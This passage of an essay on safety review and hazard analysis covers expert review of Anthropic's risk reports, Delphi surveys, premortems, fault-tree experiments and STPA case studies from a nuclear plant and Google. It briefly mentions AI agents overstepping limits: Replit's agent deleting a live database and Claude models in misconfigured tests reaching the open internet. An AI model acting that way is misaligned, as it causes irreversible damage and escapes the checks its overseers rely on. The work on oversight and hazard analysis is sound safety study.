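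Expert reviewers can also dismiss an implausible danger quickly. METR thought Opus 4 might be able to do hour-long programming tasks reliably if it were run at great expense, for example by making 1,000 attempts and taking a vote. A team using FMEA would probably have had to keep this possibility in every step of the analysis. METR dismissed it in a few sentences because the method was impractical and because a model that could do such tasks would still be far from capable of serious sabotage. METR wrote down these reasons, so readers who disagree can see which one they dispute.

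Finally, experts can roughly keep up with the pace of releases. METR drafted its review of the Opus 4.6 report in 14 days. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's alignment before using it more widely as an agent inside the company, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes. A team is very unlikely to complete a full STPA of the company in a day. But reviewers with 24 hours will mostly find problems they already know how to look for.

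### When is expert judgement valid?

People tend to trust a safety estimate more if it comes from experts, from several experts rather than one, or from a formal method of questioning them. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (2017), the safety researchers Rae and Alexander asked whether these features make estimates more valid or only make people more confident in them.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, known for his work on errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, known for his admiring studies of experts such as fire commanders, tried to settle when intuition deserves trust. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions. The situation must be regular enough to be predictable, and the expert must have had a long time to learn those regularities, with feedback on the results. A fire commander, for example, sees within minutes whether a judgement about a burning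 building was right.

Reviewers of AI agents get some feedback of this kind on ordinary faults but almost none on catastrophes. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe in the coming year at one in 100 and another puts it at one in 10,000, a hundredfold difference. If the year passes without a catastrophe, we learn almost nothing about who was right, because the first expert gave that outcome a probability of 99% and the second 99.99%. An estimate of "very low" is even harder to score because it could describe either number.

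If one expert's judgement is doubtful, a group may do better. The best-known way to organise a group is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. The experts answer separately and anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and often the reasons for them, then answer again, usually over several rounds. The method is meant to let experts learn from each other without deferring to the most senior or the loudest.

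In an early trial of this method, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to reduce American arms production by a set amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. By the fifth questionnaire they ranged from 167 to 360. The experts agreed much more closely by then, but nobody could tell whether their answers were more accurate.

Delphi does fairly well on questions whose answers can be checked. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple pooling of separate judgements in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties. Many of the participants, though, were students answering general-knowledge questions. The results are a decent reason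 to prefer Delphi to a meeting, but they are weak evidence that it produces good estimates of rare disasters.

Anthropic's staff survey departed from the Delphi method in an important way. A Delphi organiser follows up anonymously with every respondent, whereas Anthropic sent direct messages only to people whose answers implied more risk. All the answers that then changed moved towards less risk. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges, which gave it no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But even slight pressure may be enough to change someone's answer when they have to explain to a colleague why they gave an inconvenient one.

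Even without pressure, people can be wrong about tools they use every day. METR based some of its scepticism about the survey on its own research. In a trial it published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. They took 19% longer with the tools, but afterwards estimated that the tools had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since, so they may no longer slow programmers down, but there is no obvious reason why users would have become better judges of their own speed.

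The programmers in that trial overrated AI, but forecasters seem more likely to underrate its progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This matters for the risk reports because their low ratings have depended heavily on what the models cannot yet do. If an expert's knowledge of capabilities is a year out of date, an argument that was sound for last year's model may no longer hold for the current one.

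### Who chooses the reviewers, and what they may see

How far an expert's verdict can be trusted also depends on the expert's access and independence. METR has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, though it has accepted free use of models and computing credits. But Anthropic still chose METR, decided when to share a draft and controlled what the reviewers could see.

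In remarks about the pilot that somebody reposted on a forum, METR conceded that it had taken many claims on good faith and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. Readers of the published reviews also have to take some claims on good faith, because they can't judge the private explanations from Anthropic that led METR to withdraw or soften several objections to the Opus 4.6 report.

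Anthropic had some control over publication too. It checked METR's pilot review for confidential information and asked for no changes. The terms for both 2026 reviews gave it a general right to veto publication. METR described this as a feature of the pilot stage and wanted to limit the right to redactions in future. Anthropic didn't use the veto. METR reworded one minor point about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor. Still, a reviewer who knows the company can block publication may soften a criticism without being asked, and the published text wouldn't show it.

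Later arrangements gave METR more freedom in some respects. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from several companies' internal use of AI, and the participants had no right to approve its publication. METR cautioned that even this assessment was not designed to provide robust accountability. After Claude models in misconfigured cybersecurity tests reached the open internet, Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, gives METR wide-ranging access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information. These terms are much better than one interview, though METR got them after the incidents.

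Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, can now demand an external audit of the risk reports, though it had not done so for the August report, according to The Next Web. But Anthropic still writes the standards. Its threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people, and it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In the August report, Anthropic accepts that its models may meet the old description but maintains that they do not meet the new one. There may be good reasons for the change, but a reviewer who checks only whether a model meets the current threshold will not examine them.

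In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies embed outside evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. Evaluators who work inside a company every day are more likely to hear about something like the contractor platforms, which no draft report would have mentioned, but they may also come to depend on the goodwill of the staff around them. How well this works will depend largely on who appoints the evaluators and whether the company can stop them from publishing.

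## Does assuming failure help people find its causes? Premortem and fault-tree experiments

Expert reviewers and people who draw fault trees both depend on what comes to mind. In theory, people should think of more causes when they assume that a failure has happened and try to explain it than when they ask whether it could happen. Psychologists have tested this idea since the 1980s, mostly on students and on plans unrelated to AI.

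The simplest way to use the idea is the premortem, which Gary Klein described in a 2007 article. In *The premortem*, Collins says that team members privately write down their reasons for the assumed failure, including those they would normally keep quiet about out of politeness. They take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the team has recorded them all. The manager then uses the list to strengthen the plan.

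Klein's examples suggest that the exercise works partly by getting people to speak. One team was developing software for military officers who plan air campaigns. During the premortem, a member who had been silent until then said that the software wouldn't run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would solve the problem but had been reluctant to mention it. On another team, nobody mentioned an approaching corporate review during the 90-minute kickoff meeting. The premortem revealed that the plan left too little time to prepare for it.

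At a company that makes AI agents, the silent person might be an engineer who knows that a safeguard is off on one platform. The inventor of a technique naturally remembers its successes, so these stories can't show how often it works.

### Where the 30% figure comes from

Advocates of the premortem often cite an experiment from 1989, *Back to the future*, in which Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to give reasons for events. Looking back at an event normally differs from looking ahead in two ways: the event is in the past, and it is certain. The researchers wanted to know which of these makes explanation easier. For an agent that pays a firm's bills, the possible wordings would be something like this:

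| | Uncertain | Certain |
|---|---|---|
| **Future** | The agent may pay a fake invoice next month. Why might it? | The agent will pay a fake invoice next month. Why? |
| **Past** | The agent may have paid a fake invoice last month. Why might it have? | The agent paid a fake invoice last month. Why? |

People who treated the event as certain gave about 30% more reasons than people who treated it as uncertain. The certainty seems to have mattered more than when the event was set. If so, the leader of a premortem can do without an elaborate story set in the future, as long as they stop the team from arguing about whether the failure could really happen.

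The date of an imagined outcome may still affect the kind of reasons people give for it. *Temporal Perspective and Attributions* (1992) describes earlier findings as apparently contradictory. Its participants imagined themselves or somebody else succeeding or failing in the past, present or future. The paper concludes that the passage of time changes how much people attribute an outcome to lasting rather than temporary causes. For an agent, a lasting cause might be the design of its permissions, and a temporary one might be a badly worded request. A review needs both kinds, so it may be worth asking for each explicitly.

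Klein's article made the 1989 result sound stronger than it was. He wrote that imagining an event had already happened increases "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. As Collins points out, the experimenters didn't assess the quality of the reasons, so they couldn't say how many were correct. Suppose a team that would ordinarily list 10 ways for the agent to pay a fake invoice now lists 13. The experimenters would have counted the same gain whether the three additions included the one that later costs the firm money, only reworded "the agent misreads the invoice", or described dangers that the bank's own checks already rule out.

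Hindsight bias could plausibly explain why certainty would help. In the mid-1970s, Fischhoff and Beyth studied a form of it that they called creeping determinism. They thought that when people try to explain an event, they more readily notice facts that fit a coherent explanation. A premortem deliberately produces this effect before the event, when those facts can still be useful.

The drawback is that people who find one coherent explanation may stop looking for others. Someone with a convincing story about a forged letterhead, for example, may not go on to consider that the supplier's email account was hacked. Premortems probably reduce this problem by having each person write alone before anyone speaks, so the team starts with several explanations.

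### Shaken confidence

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, measured confidence in a plan instead. They gave 178 university students a lockdown plan for an outbreak of H1N1 (swine flu). The students assessed the plan under one of five conditions, which included doing a premortem, listing the plan's pros and cons, and listing only its cons. According to Collins, the premortem lowered students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. The students then came up with solutions, and confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

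The premortem and cons-only groups were both looking for faults, so the larger drop in confidence after the premortem suggests that assuming failure has an effect beyond that of asking for criticism. Veinott and colleagues attributed this effect to both the certainty of the failure and the focus on reasons for it, and they concluded that the technique was valuable for crisis planning.

But people can lose confidence in a plan without finding more of its hazards. Suppose two teams each begin 80% sure that a coding agent is safe to release and end up 60% sure. The first has discovered that the agent can write to the live database, so it knows what to repair. The second has only a vague feeling that "something will go wrong with the data". If the agent was safe, both teams' estimates have become less accurate. Lower confidence is an improvement only when people were overconfident. Overconfidence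 is common in planning, but an experiment with an imaginary lockdown can't confirm it.

Listing more ways to fail can even make failure seem less likely. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, asked students to list either three or 12 thoughts about succeeding or failing in a real exam. The effect depended on how easily the thoughts came as well as on their content. Three ways to fail come to mind quickly, which makes failure seem likely. Twelve are hard to think of, and a student may take that difficulty as a sign that failure is improbable. A review team told to find 50 hazards might similarly finish with a long list and an unjustified feeling that the system is fairly safe.

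The recovery in confidence after the students found solutions is also hard to interpret. It would be reasonable if the solutions were good, but people may feel reassured just because they have written something next to each problem. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) gives some grounds for this worry. It followed ten teams, with 68 members in all, that did premortems early in a year-long project to make a game. On average, each team found 17.8 different reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. Many of the reasons concerned excessive complexity, such as too many levels, yet surprisingly few teams scaled back their designs. They apparently found it easier to identify a hazard than to give up a feature, and a company about to release an agent may find giving one up harder still because it has much more at stake.

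### A torpedo plan with known surprises

A fairer test would use a plan whose real problems the experimenters know and the participants have to discover. Gallop and Bischoff ran such a test in 2016, which Collins describes in full, and it seems to be the best experiment on premortems so far. They recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers and randomly assigned them to teams of four to six. They trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem, then gave it 45 minutes to study a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. The old fuse set off the torpedo on contact with a ship, and the new one would set it off when it came close. The teams had to list the risks and recommend changes.

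The scenario came from a real project that had run into what the researchers called black swans, potentially catastrophic events that the people in charge had failed to predict. A panel of senior faculty scored the teams' work without knowing which technique each team had used. They rated every risk for creativity and plausibility, and counted it as a "quality" risk if it scored above 70 on both. They also checked whether it matched one of the black swans. The premortem teams found significantly more quality risks, were better at finding the black swans, and suggested better changes to the plan.

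This result is much more relevant to pre-deployment review than the 30% figure, because it includes identified risks that matched a record of what went wrong. The participants were also professionals working on a technical system. But the team sizes imply that there were only 17 to 25 of them, and they all studied the same project. The experiment also provides little evidence about false alarms, because a risk that a panel judged plausible may not have been real.

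It is also unclear which part of the premortem helped. If the teams followed Klein's usual steps, they differed from the brainstormers in at least two ways, by assuming that the plan had failed and by writing down their ideas privately before talking. Private writing has advantages of its own. Mullen, Johnson and Salas combined earlier brainstorming experiments in 1991 and found that groups talking together produced fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need a third set of teams that wrote privately about what might go wrong, without assuming that the plan had failed.

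This may not matter much to a company choosing a method, since it can adopt the whole package. It matters more for backward analysis in general, because an analyst who draws a fault tree alone gets the benefit of assuming failure but not of having several people write separately. Gallop and Bischoff also set a fairly low bar by comparing the premortem with a 45-minute brainstorm, rather than with an audit by people who had weeks to study the system, as METR did with Anthropic's reports.

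Evidence from working organisations is more favourable but less rigorous. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years of projects at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina. The reviewers strongly favoured the technique, but the site had already credited it with greatly improving its search for risks, and EFCOG was writing it up as a best practice. The review does show that engineers at the site kept using the method for years.

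### The missing branches of a fault tree

Premortems produce unstructured lists of possible causes. A fault tree, like the one drawn earlier for Replit's agent, arranges the causes in branches, which makes it easier to see how they combine. It may also make the analysis look more complete than it is.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested this with the familiar problem of a car that won't start. Their full tree had seven main branches, each with more detailed causes underneath. Six were specific, and the seventh was "all other problems". They asked people to imagine 100 cases of a car not starting and estimate how many belonged to each branch. Other people did the same with a pruned tree, from which the researchers had removed three specific branches without telling them.

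The cars had not changed, so anyone who noticed the gap should have moved the missing cases into "all other problems". The table gives the average estimates from one of the student experiments, rounded to whole cases.

| Branch | Full tree | Pruned tree, if readers had allowed for the gap | Pruned tree, actual estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charge | 26 | 26 | 43 |
| Starting system | 20 | removed | removed |
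| Fuel system | 19 | 19 | 31 |
| Ignition system | 14 | removed | removed |
| Other engine problems | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Vandalism | 5 | removed | removed |
| All other problems | 8 | 47 | 14 |

The last row should have grown about sixfold, but it less than doubled. People spread most of the missing cases over the branches they could still see. When the researchers removed the battery, fuel and engine branches instead, students should have put 61 cases under "all other problems" but put only 23 there.

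Because students may not know much about cars, the researchers repeated the test with experienced mechanics. The mechanics' training helped them do better than the students, but they still put only about half as many cases in the last branch as they should have. Reviewers of a new kind of AI agent will probably overlook a larger share of what is missing, because mechanics see dead starter motors every week and hardly anyone has that kind of experience with serious agent failures.

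In 1988, Hirt and Castellan offered a more charitable explanation of the results, arguing that people who see a pruned tree redefine the remaining branches. A student who finds no branch for the starting system might reasonably file a faulty starter under "battery", since with either fault the car stays silent when the driver turns the key. This would account for some of the rise from 26 to 43 without the student having forgotten starters. Even so, a garage that relied on the student's estimates would stock too many batteries, and a company could make the same mistake with its safeguards.

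Another limit of the experiment is that the right answers in the table are estimates by people who saw the full tree, not counts from a repair shop. The students were also reading a tree that somebody else had drawn. An analyst who builds her own has to search for causes, so she may be more aware of where she stopped looking. But the managers who decide on a release are in much the same position as the students, because they receive a finished diagram and have to judge whether it covers enough. A manager who judged the pruned tree as the students did would conclude that its named branches cover 86% of the problem, while people who saw the full tree put the same branches at 53%.

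How an analyst divides up the causes also influences readers. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people gave a cause more weight when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one. Adding detail made little difference. An expert in prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a document that the agent reads, might draw separate branches for emails, web pages and attachments but put everything about passwords in a single box. Readers will tend to think that prompt injection is the larger danger, although it has more branches only because the analyst knows it best.

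An "all other problems" branch therefore gives little protection, because people underestimate how much belongs in it. It would probably help more to have several people write down causes privately before they see a tree, as in a premortem, and then to check whether every cause has a place in the diagram. In the Replit case, someone who used forks as safe copies might have written "the copy still changes the original", which would have exposed the missing branch. Whether professional teams working separately would fill each other's gaps is a question for studies in hospitals and chemical plants.

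### A premortem of an AI-enabled terrorist attack

Researchers have begun to apply the premortem to catastrophes involving AI. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock and Antonia Juelich, considers how terrorists might carry out the first major attack with the help of AI, covering cyber, biological and chemical attacks. Harvard's Belfer Center published the paper on 15 October 2026. According to Casper, its thresholds for a major attack come from laws on advanced AI. They are close to those in California's SB 53: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

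The paper works backward from an assumed attack, using current evidence to examine which mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to it. Outside experts did this analysis, whereas in Klein's procedure a project's own team privately lists reasons for its failure. The analysis covers decisions made throughout a model's life, not just the model's behaviour. The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions about how the first attack may occur, worded so that events could prove them wrong.

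Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* argues that how well a model can be safeguarded depends on who controls access to it. Casper explains that the developer of a closed model, which people can use only through the developer's own service, can limit what the model learns about dangerous subjects, train it to refuse harmful requests, monitor conversations and watch for suspicious users. He thinks a developer who uses all of these together and well can make a model very secure against misuse, though not perfectly so. Open models, which anyone can download and alter, have far fewer reliable safeguards. The article therefore predicts that a major attack will involve either an open model or a poorly protected closed one.

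The second possibility can occur even at a careful company, as with Anthropic's missing filters on its contractor platforms. An analyst who starts from the list of safeguards may only check that each one works, but starting from an attack and asking how the attacker got past them gives the analyst a reason to check where each one is switched on.

Casper also says that open models tend to trail the most advanced closed ones by about six months. If that continues, strong safeguards on a closed model give society some time to prepare before open models catch up. He expects a major incident eventually and sees credible risks within months or a year or two. An exercise that begins by assuming an attack can't show that one is likely, so that forecast needs separate evidence, such as how quickly earlier capabilities spread.

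Nobody has yet been able to check the predictions. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (December 2026), Juelich wrote that none of the cases she knew of in which terrorists had used AI had reached the scale of a mass-casualty attack. If the first such attack comes, it will test the predictions against a single event, and an investigator who has read them may be inclined to see matches. Researchers could test the method sooner by having a second group of experts study the same evidence without assuming an attack. A panel that didn't know which group had written which list could then compare the weaknesses each had found. Companies could look for those weaknesses in their own systems, which would at least show which warnings were false alarms.

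## Hazard analysis tested on known accidents: a nuclear plant and Google's servers

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, compared hazard analysis methods for the digital controls of nuclear plants in a 2013 report. While preparing the report, EPRI ran a blind test of one method using a real malfunction at a nuclear plant. Google has used STPA, one of the methods in the report, on its own software and has described how the findings relate to a real outage.

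EPRI's team presented its report to a committee that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the discussion appears in NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013). Ray Torok, EPRI's project manager, told the committee that engineers at member companies found the traditional methods less effective than they would like for digital equipment. An FMEA that starts from every small part also wastes effort, because many of the failures it examines don't affect safety. Torok guessed that analysts who first worked backwards from the events they cared about might cut an FMEA from 1,000 pages to 100, but said he didn't know.

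### A pump that switched itself off

A high-pressure coolant injection system pumps water into a reactor in an emergency. A steam turbine drives the pump. Steam reaches the turbine through several valves, including the steam admission valve, which opens when the system starts, and the governor valve, which controls the turbine's speed.

At one plant, operators pressed the start button during a routine test and the system turned itself off. They tried two or three times, with the same result. The steam admission valve was closed but leaking, so the turbine was already turning at about 700 revolutions per minute (rpm) before anyone pressed the button. The rest followed from the way the engineers had designed the software:

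1. The software resets the governor valve to its closed position only after the turbine has slowed to a set speed, apparently 100 rpm. The leak kept the turbine above that speed, so the governor valve stayed wide open.
2. When the operators pressed the button, the steam admission valve began to open and the turbine sped up.
3. The software does not register a start command until the steam admission valve is 17% open. Before that point, it closes the governor valve if the turbine reaches 1,000 rpm, in order to protect the turbine.
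4. A turbine starting from rest cannot reach 1,000 rpm that early, but one starting from 700 rpm can. The software closed the governor valve and the pump stopped.

The operators could not see any of this, because their display showed the flow of water but not the speed of the turbine.

Bruce Geddes, a member of EPRI's team, gave a block diagram of the system to two researchers at MIT, John Thomas and Blandine Antoine, without telling them about the event. They applied STPA and came back about three days later with a list of things that could make the system misbehave. Geddes found the event's actual cause on the list and told them to stop. He had gone to his first MIT workshop on the method as a sceptic and told the committee that the result shocked him.

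This is good evidence that STPA can find an obscure cause. The analysts had to connect a leak, a reset speed and a race between two signals, and Geddes, who judged their answer, had no obvious stake in the method. But he already knew the cause, and he had chosen an event that suited STPA because it arose mainly from interactions between parts. Thomas was also not a typical analyst, since he later co-wrote the STPA handbook. And because Geddes ended the exercise when he saw the cause, the exercise doesn't show how many of the other entries were real dangers.

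Geddes also said that a design FMEA (one that examines individual components) or a fault tree would have missed the event. This was his opinion, not the result of a second blind test. He argued that everything had worked as designed, but a committee member, Dennis Bley, pointed out that the steam admission valve had not. An ordinary FMEA might well have included the line "steam admission valve leaks". The analyst would then have had to realise that a small leak could set the turbine rolling, and that a rolling turbine would reach 1,000 rpm before the software registered the start command. An analyst could easily have stopped at the rolling turbine, because a form with one row for each part gives little reason to think about timing.

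### A dropped screw

EPRI's team tried other methods on the pump system that supplies cooling water to a plant's condenser, which had also been involved in a real event. After one of two communication modules in a control cabinet failed, technicians who came to replace it while the system was running dropped a screw. The screw short-circuited the backplane, the board that connects the modules, and knocked out the second module. Half of the control system lost contact with the other half. The valves on some of the pumps closed, as they were designed to do when a signal disappeared, and the plant shut down because it no longer had enough cooling water.

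The table compares what the different methods found in the two events.

| Event | Method | Analysts | Did they know about the event? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pump turns itself off | STPA | Two MIT researchers | No | They listed the cause within about three days |
| The plant loses cooling pumps | Design FMEA | EPRI's team | Apparently yes | They missed the failed backplane |
| The plant loses cooling pumps | Fault tree | EPRI's team | Apparently yes | They found that losing two modules was enough to cause the event |
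| The plant loses cooling pumps | HAZOP | EPRI's team and a trained facilitator | Yes | They found that a failed backplane could disable both modules |

The engineers who missed the backplane had been doing FMEAs for about 30 years. Geddes said they could and should have found it. They found it with HAZOP when they considered one deviation from the design, a module with no signal. They needed help from a facilitator who worked on nuclear submarines for Rolls-Royce and took them through the method at least twice. They had also already studied the system using two other methods, so HAZOP may have succeeded partly because it came after them.

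The table does not support ranking the methods, because STPA and HAZOP succeeded on different events and only the STPA analysts did not know about theirs beforehand. Effort is also hard to compare. The analysis that took only three days was done by two specialists, who worked on one small system and stopped early. Geddes estimated that the report would have been 500 or 600 pages long if his team had completed every method on every example.

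Expert reviewers can catch omissions in a hazard analysis. Committee member John Stetkar noticed that a table in the cooling-water example left out a possible failure, in which valves that should stay closed open by themselves. Dave Blanchard of EPRI's team replied that the fault tree included this failure, but he could not say why the table did not. Stetkar worried that engineers would follow the examples like recipes and repeat any omissions.

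### "No single method" and a stronger claim

When EPRI's team returned to the committee in November 2014, it compared the strengths of six approaches. The presenters said that no single method was sufficient and that analysts had to combine several (Antonescu and Lai, 2015, *Certification of the Minutes of the Meeting of the ACRS Subcommittee*).

EPRI kept this position in later work on cyber security, for which Sandia National Laboratories developed HAZCADS, a combination of STPA and fault trees. The analyst uses STPA to list unsafe commands, then adds them to an ordinary fault tree as possible causes. Williams and Clark (2019), in *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis in Nuclear Power*, applied it to an invented but realistic system that feeds water to steam generators. The ordinary fault tree had 36 cut sets, which are combinations of events that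 are enough to cause the loss. Adding the unsafe commands raised the number to 256, and 100 of these contained only unsafe commands, with no broken hardware. The analysis also showed that eight of the system's 18 digital components did not contribute to the loss, so a plant could spend less on protecting them. But an invented system has no accident record, so nobody can say how many of the 220 new combinations would occur.

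By 2022, EPRI was more enthusiastic about STPA. Gibson (2022), in *Risk Informed Design*, called it "efficient and proven", though EPRI still used it as one part of a larger process.

Advocates of STPA make the stronger claim that it finds every cause other techniques find, and more. The *STPA Primer* calls the causes identified with STPA a "superset" of those identified with other techniques. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes seminars and workshops that introduced 59 NRC staff members to the method, and reports that participants found real flaws in control systems that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. Thomas had been one of the analysts in EPRI's blind test, so this confirmation is not fully independent.

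The NRC participants thought STPA would usefully complement the agency's existing work, but they noted that the quality of an analysis depends on the competence of the people who do it, and that the NRC had no criteria for judging that competence. This seems to me the more important finding for anyone choosing a method, because "superset" describes what STPA can find when skilled analysts use it, and a company's own analysts may be less skilled.

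### Loviisa: the same hazards for more work

Koivisto (2025) tested the superset claim fairly directly in a Finnish study, *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment of the Loviisa Nuclear Power*. The study used STPA on a system that tops up the water in a pool of spent nuclear fuel if the normal cooling fails. The plant already had a risk model of this system, built from an FMEA and a separate study of human error. The FMEA listed 40 ways 27 components could fail, and the human error study listed four operator errors.

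STPA matched all 40 failures and all four errors, and it described the errors in more detail. For example, the risk model used a single probability that operators would either fail to see that they needed the system or fail to operate it. With STPA, Koivisto could separate possible causes that call for different remedies, such as an operator following the wrong procedure, connecting the pump to an empty tank, or being unable to reach a valve because of flooding or radiation.

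Even so, Koivisto concluded that for this kind of risk assessment the benefits were "not enough to justify its use". The method took extra time and produced many scenarios without ranking them. He thought FMEA was probably more effective at finding failures of single components. Experts he spoke to valued the control diagram most, because it combined information from many documents in one picture.

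So STPA may find everything the older methods find and still not be worth the effort. But the system was an unfavorable test for STPA because it was simple and almost entirely hand-operated, and Koivisto expected the method to become more useful as plants rely more on software. He also checked his results against a model, not an accident, so the comparison would not reveal a danger missing from both. He does not say whether he had studied the model before he began, which would have made the matches easier to find.

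### Google's quota incident

Google's systems are at the other extreme, with an enormous amount of software and few moving parts. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, first used STPA in 2020, and the company illustrates the method with an incident from 2021.

Google gives each internal service a quota of computing resources. A program called the quota rightsizer monitors how much each service uses and reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. In STPA's terms, the reduction is a control action, and it becomes unsafe if the new quota is smaller than the service needs. The analysts asked how this could happen. Engineers had paid a lot of attention to the formula for adjusting quotas, but they understood much less about the complicated calculation of each service's usage that the rightsizer relied on. If the usage figure was too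 low, the rightsizer would work as designed and still cut the quota below what the service needed.

In 2021, the rightsizer received a wrong figure for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. As a precaution, the system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but it never notified anyone that a reduction was pending. The quota then fell, and a major outage followed.

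A reviewer who drew the feedback arrows would have had to ask who learned about the delay. With a checklist, the reviewer could have ticked "reductions are delayed" without asking, because the delay looks like a sound safeguard on paper.

It is less clear whether STPA predicted this outage. Google describes the dangerous scenario before the incident, but doesn't say that the analysts worked in that order. If they already knew about the outage, that may be why one scenario "quickly jumped out" at them. Google also uses a companion method, CAST, to investigate past incidents, including one in which Google Maps misnamed cities, so the quota story could be an example of either method.

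Google also claims that its teams have found hundreds of scenarios in some of its most complex systems and fixed them before they caused outages, and that each analysis took only weeks of engineers' work. Google doesn't say how many scenarios turned out to be harmless or impossible, so the total could be high because the search was very productive or because Google defined a scenario broadly.

### A closed road that stays open on the map

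*STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) gives a more recent example that is easier to check. The system it describes takes lists of closed roads from an outside supplier and marks the closures on Google Maps. It compares each new list with the previous one and sends Maps only the changes.

Suppose 25th Street appears on the list for the first time, and the system's command to close it never takes effect. When the next list arrives, 25th Street is on both the old list and the new one, so the system finds no change and sends nothing. The map will show drivers an open road for as long as the closure lasts. The system treats its last list as a record of what the map shows, and it has no way to detect a mismatch.

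The presenters say that no component failed. That is a little generous, since something must have stopped the command, but large computer systems often lose commands and a good design allows for this. The analysts found the flaw from design documents, and the presenters put the work at 26 hours of engineers' time, compared with months if the flaw had been found later.

Klein and colleagues also say that using STPA prevented the incident. Nobody can verify that, because another engineer might have noticed the problem during testing. The flaw itself can be confirmed by following the lists through the three steps, or by deliberately blocking one command and watching the map. This makes the example more convincing than the quota story, even though there was no accident to compare it with. They also plotted possible fixes by effort and impact, which partly provides the ranking that Koivisto found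 missing.

### How much does a match prove?

In both EPRI's test and Google's quota story, someone who knew about an incident found it among the analysts' scenarios. How impressive this is depends on how long the list was and how loosely the judge read it. Suppose a list has 40 entries and each has a 5% chance of seeming to match an incident that the analysts did not really foresee. If the entries are independent, the chance of at least one false match is:

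1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

These numbers are invented, but they show how a long list can succeed almost automatically. An entry such as "the governor valve closes at the wrong time" would match many incidents, while one that described a leaking valve, a turbine already in motion and a late start signal would match hardly any except the real one. The entries on the MIT list seem to have been closer to the specific kind, since Geddes recalled arguing with Thomas about whether the plant's maintenance made a leak irrelevant.

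In a better test, judges would read several incident reports, some real and some made up, and say which ones the list had predicted. The test would also need to cover more than one system, because a method that finds the cause half the time has an even chance of passing a single trial, and organisations are more likely to give talks about trials that went well.

### From pumps and quotas to AI agents

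AI agents are likely to share the flaw in these cases, which is reliance on missing, wrong or unchecked information. The plant's operators could not see the turbine's speed, the quota rightsizer received a wrong figure, and the road system never checked the map. Replit's agent made a similar mistake if it did mistake a full database for an empty one. For each fact an agent relies on, a reviewer can ask where it comes from and who would notice if it were wrong. Google's experience is also directly relevant to much of what surrounds an agent, including its permissions, approval steps and backups, because these are ordinary software. If a useful analysis of one feature takes 26 hours, a company can fit it into even a hurried release.

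The valves that closed when their signal disappeared show why someone has to work out what a default does in each situation. A company might decide, as a precaution, that its agent should stop whenever the monitoring system goes down, but an agent that stops halfway through converting a database may leave it unusable.

An AI agent is harder to analyze than the plant's software, which followed fixed rules. An analyst who knew the right thresholds could work out exactly when the governor valve would close. Nobody can work out from a language model's design when it will take an empty response to mean that the database is empty. An analyst can use STPA to raise that question, but answering it takes experiments, and the answer may change with the next model.

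The list of control actions is also much less definite for an agent. EPRI's diagram of the pump had four. An agent with a shell can write and run new programs, so it can do things that nobody thought to put on a diagram. An analyst can group these actions under a heading such as "the agent changes files outside its project", but broad headings produce vague entries that match almost anything.

Researchers could run EPRI's test on agents by giving analysts a product's design documents as they stood before an incident. The main obstacle is that analysts may have already read about the best-known incidents, such as the Replit database deletion, and a language model that helps with the analysis may have been trained on the same articles. AI companies could avoid this problem by supplying unpublished near misses. Testing on these would also show whether the methods work on events that did not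 make the news.

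## Do two teams find the same hazards? Studies in hospitals and chemical plants

Only one pair of researchers took EPRI's blind test, so nobody knows whether another pair would have found the cause of the pump's malfunction. Whether teams agree matters to any company that pays for a single review, because if two competent teams list different real hazards, each has missed some.

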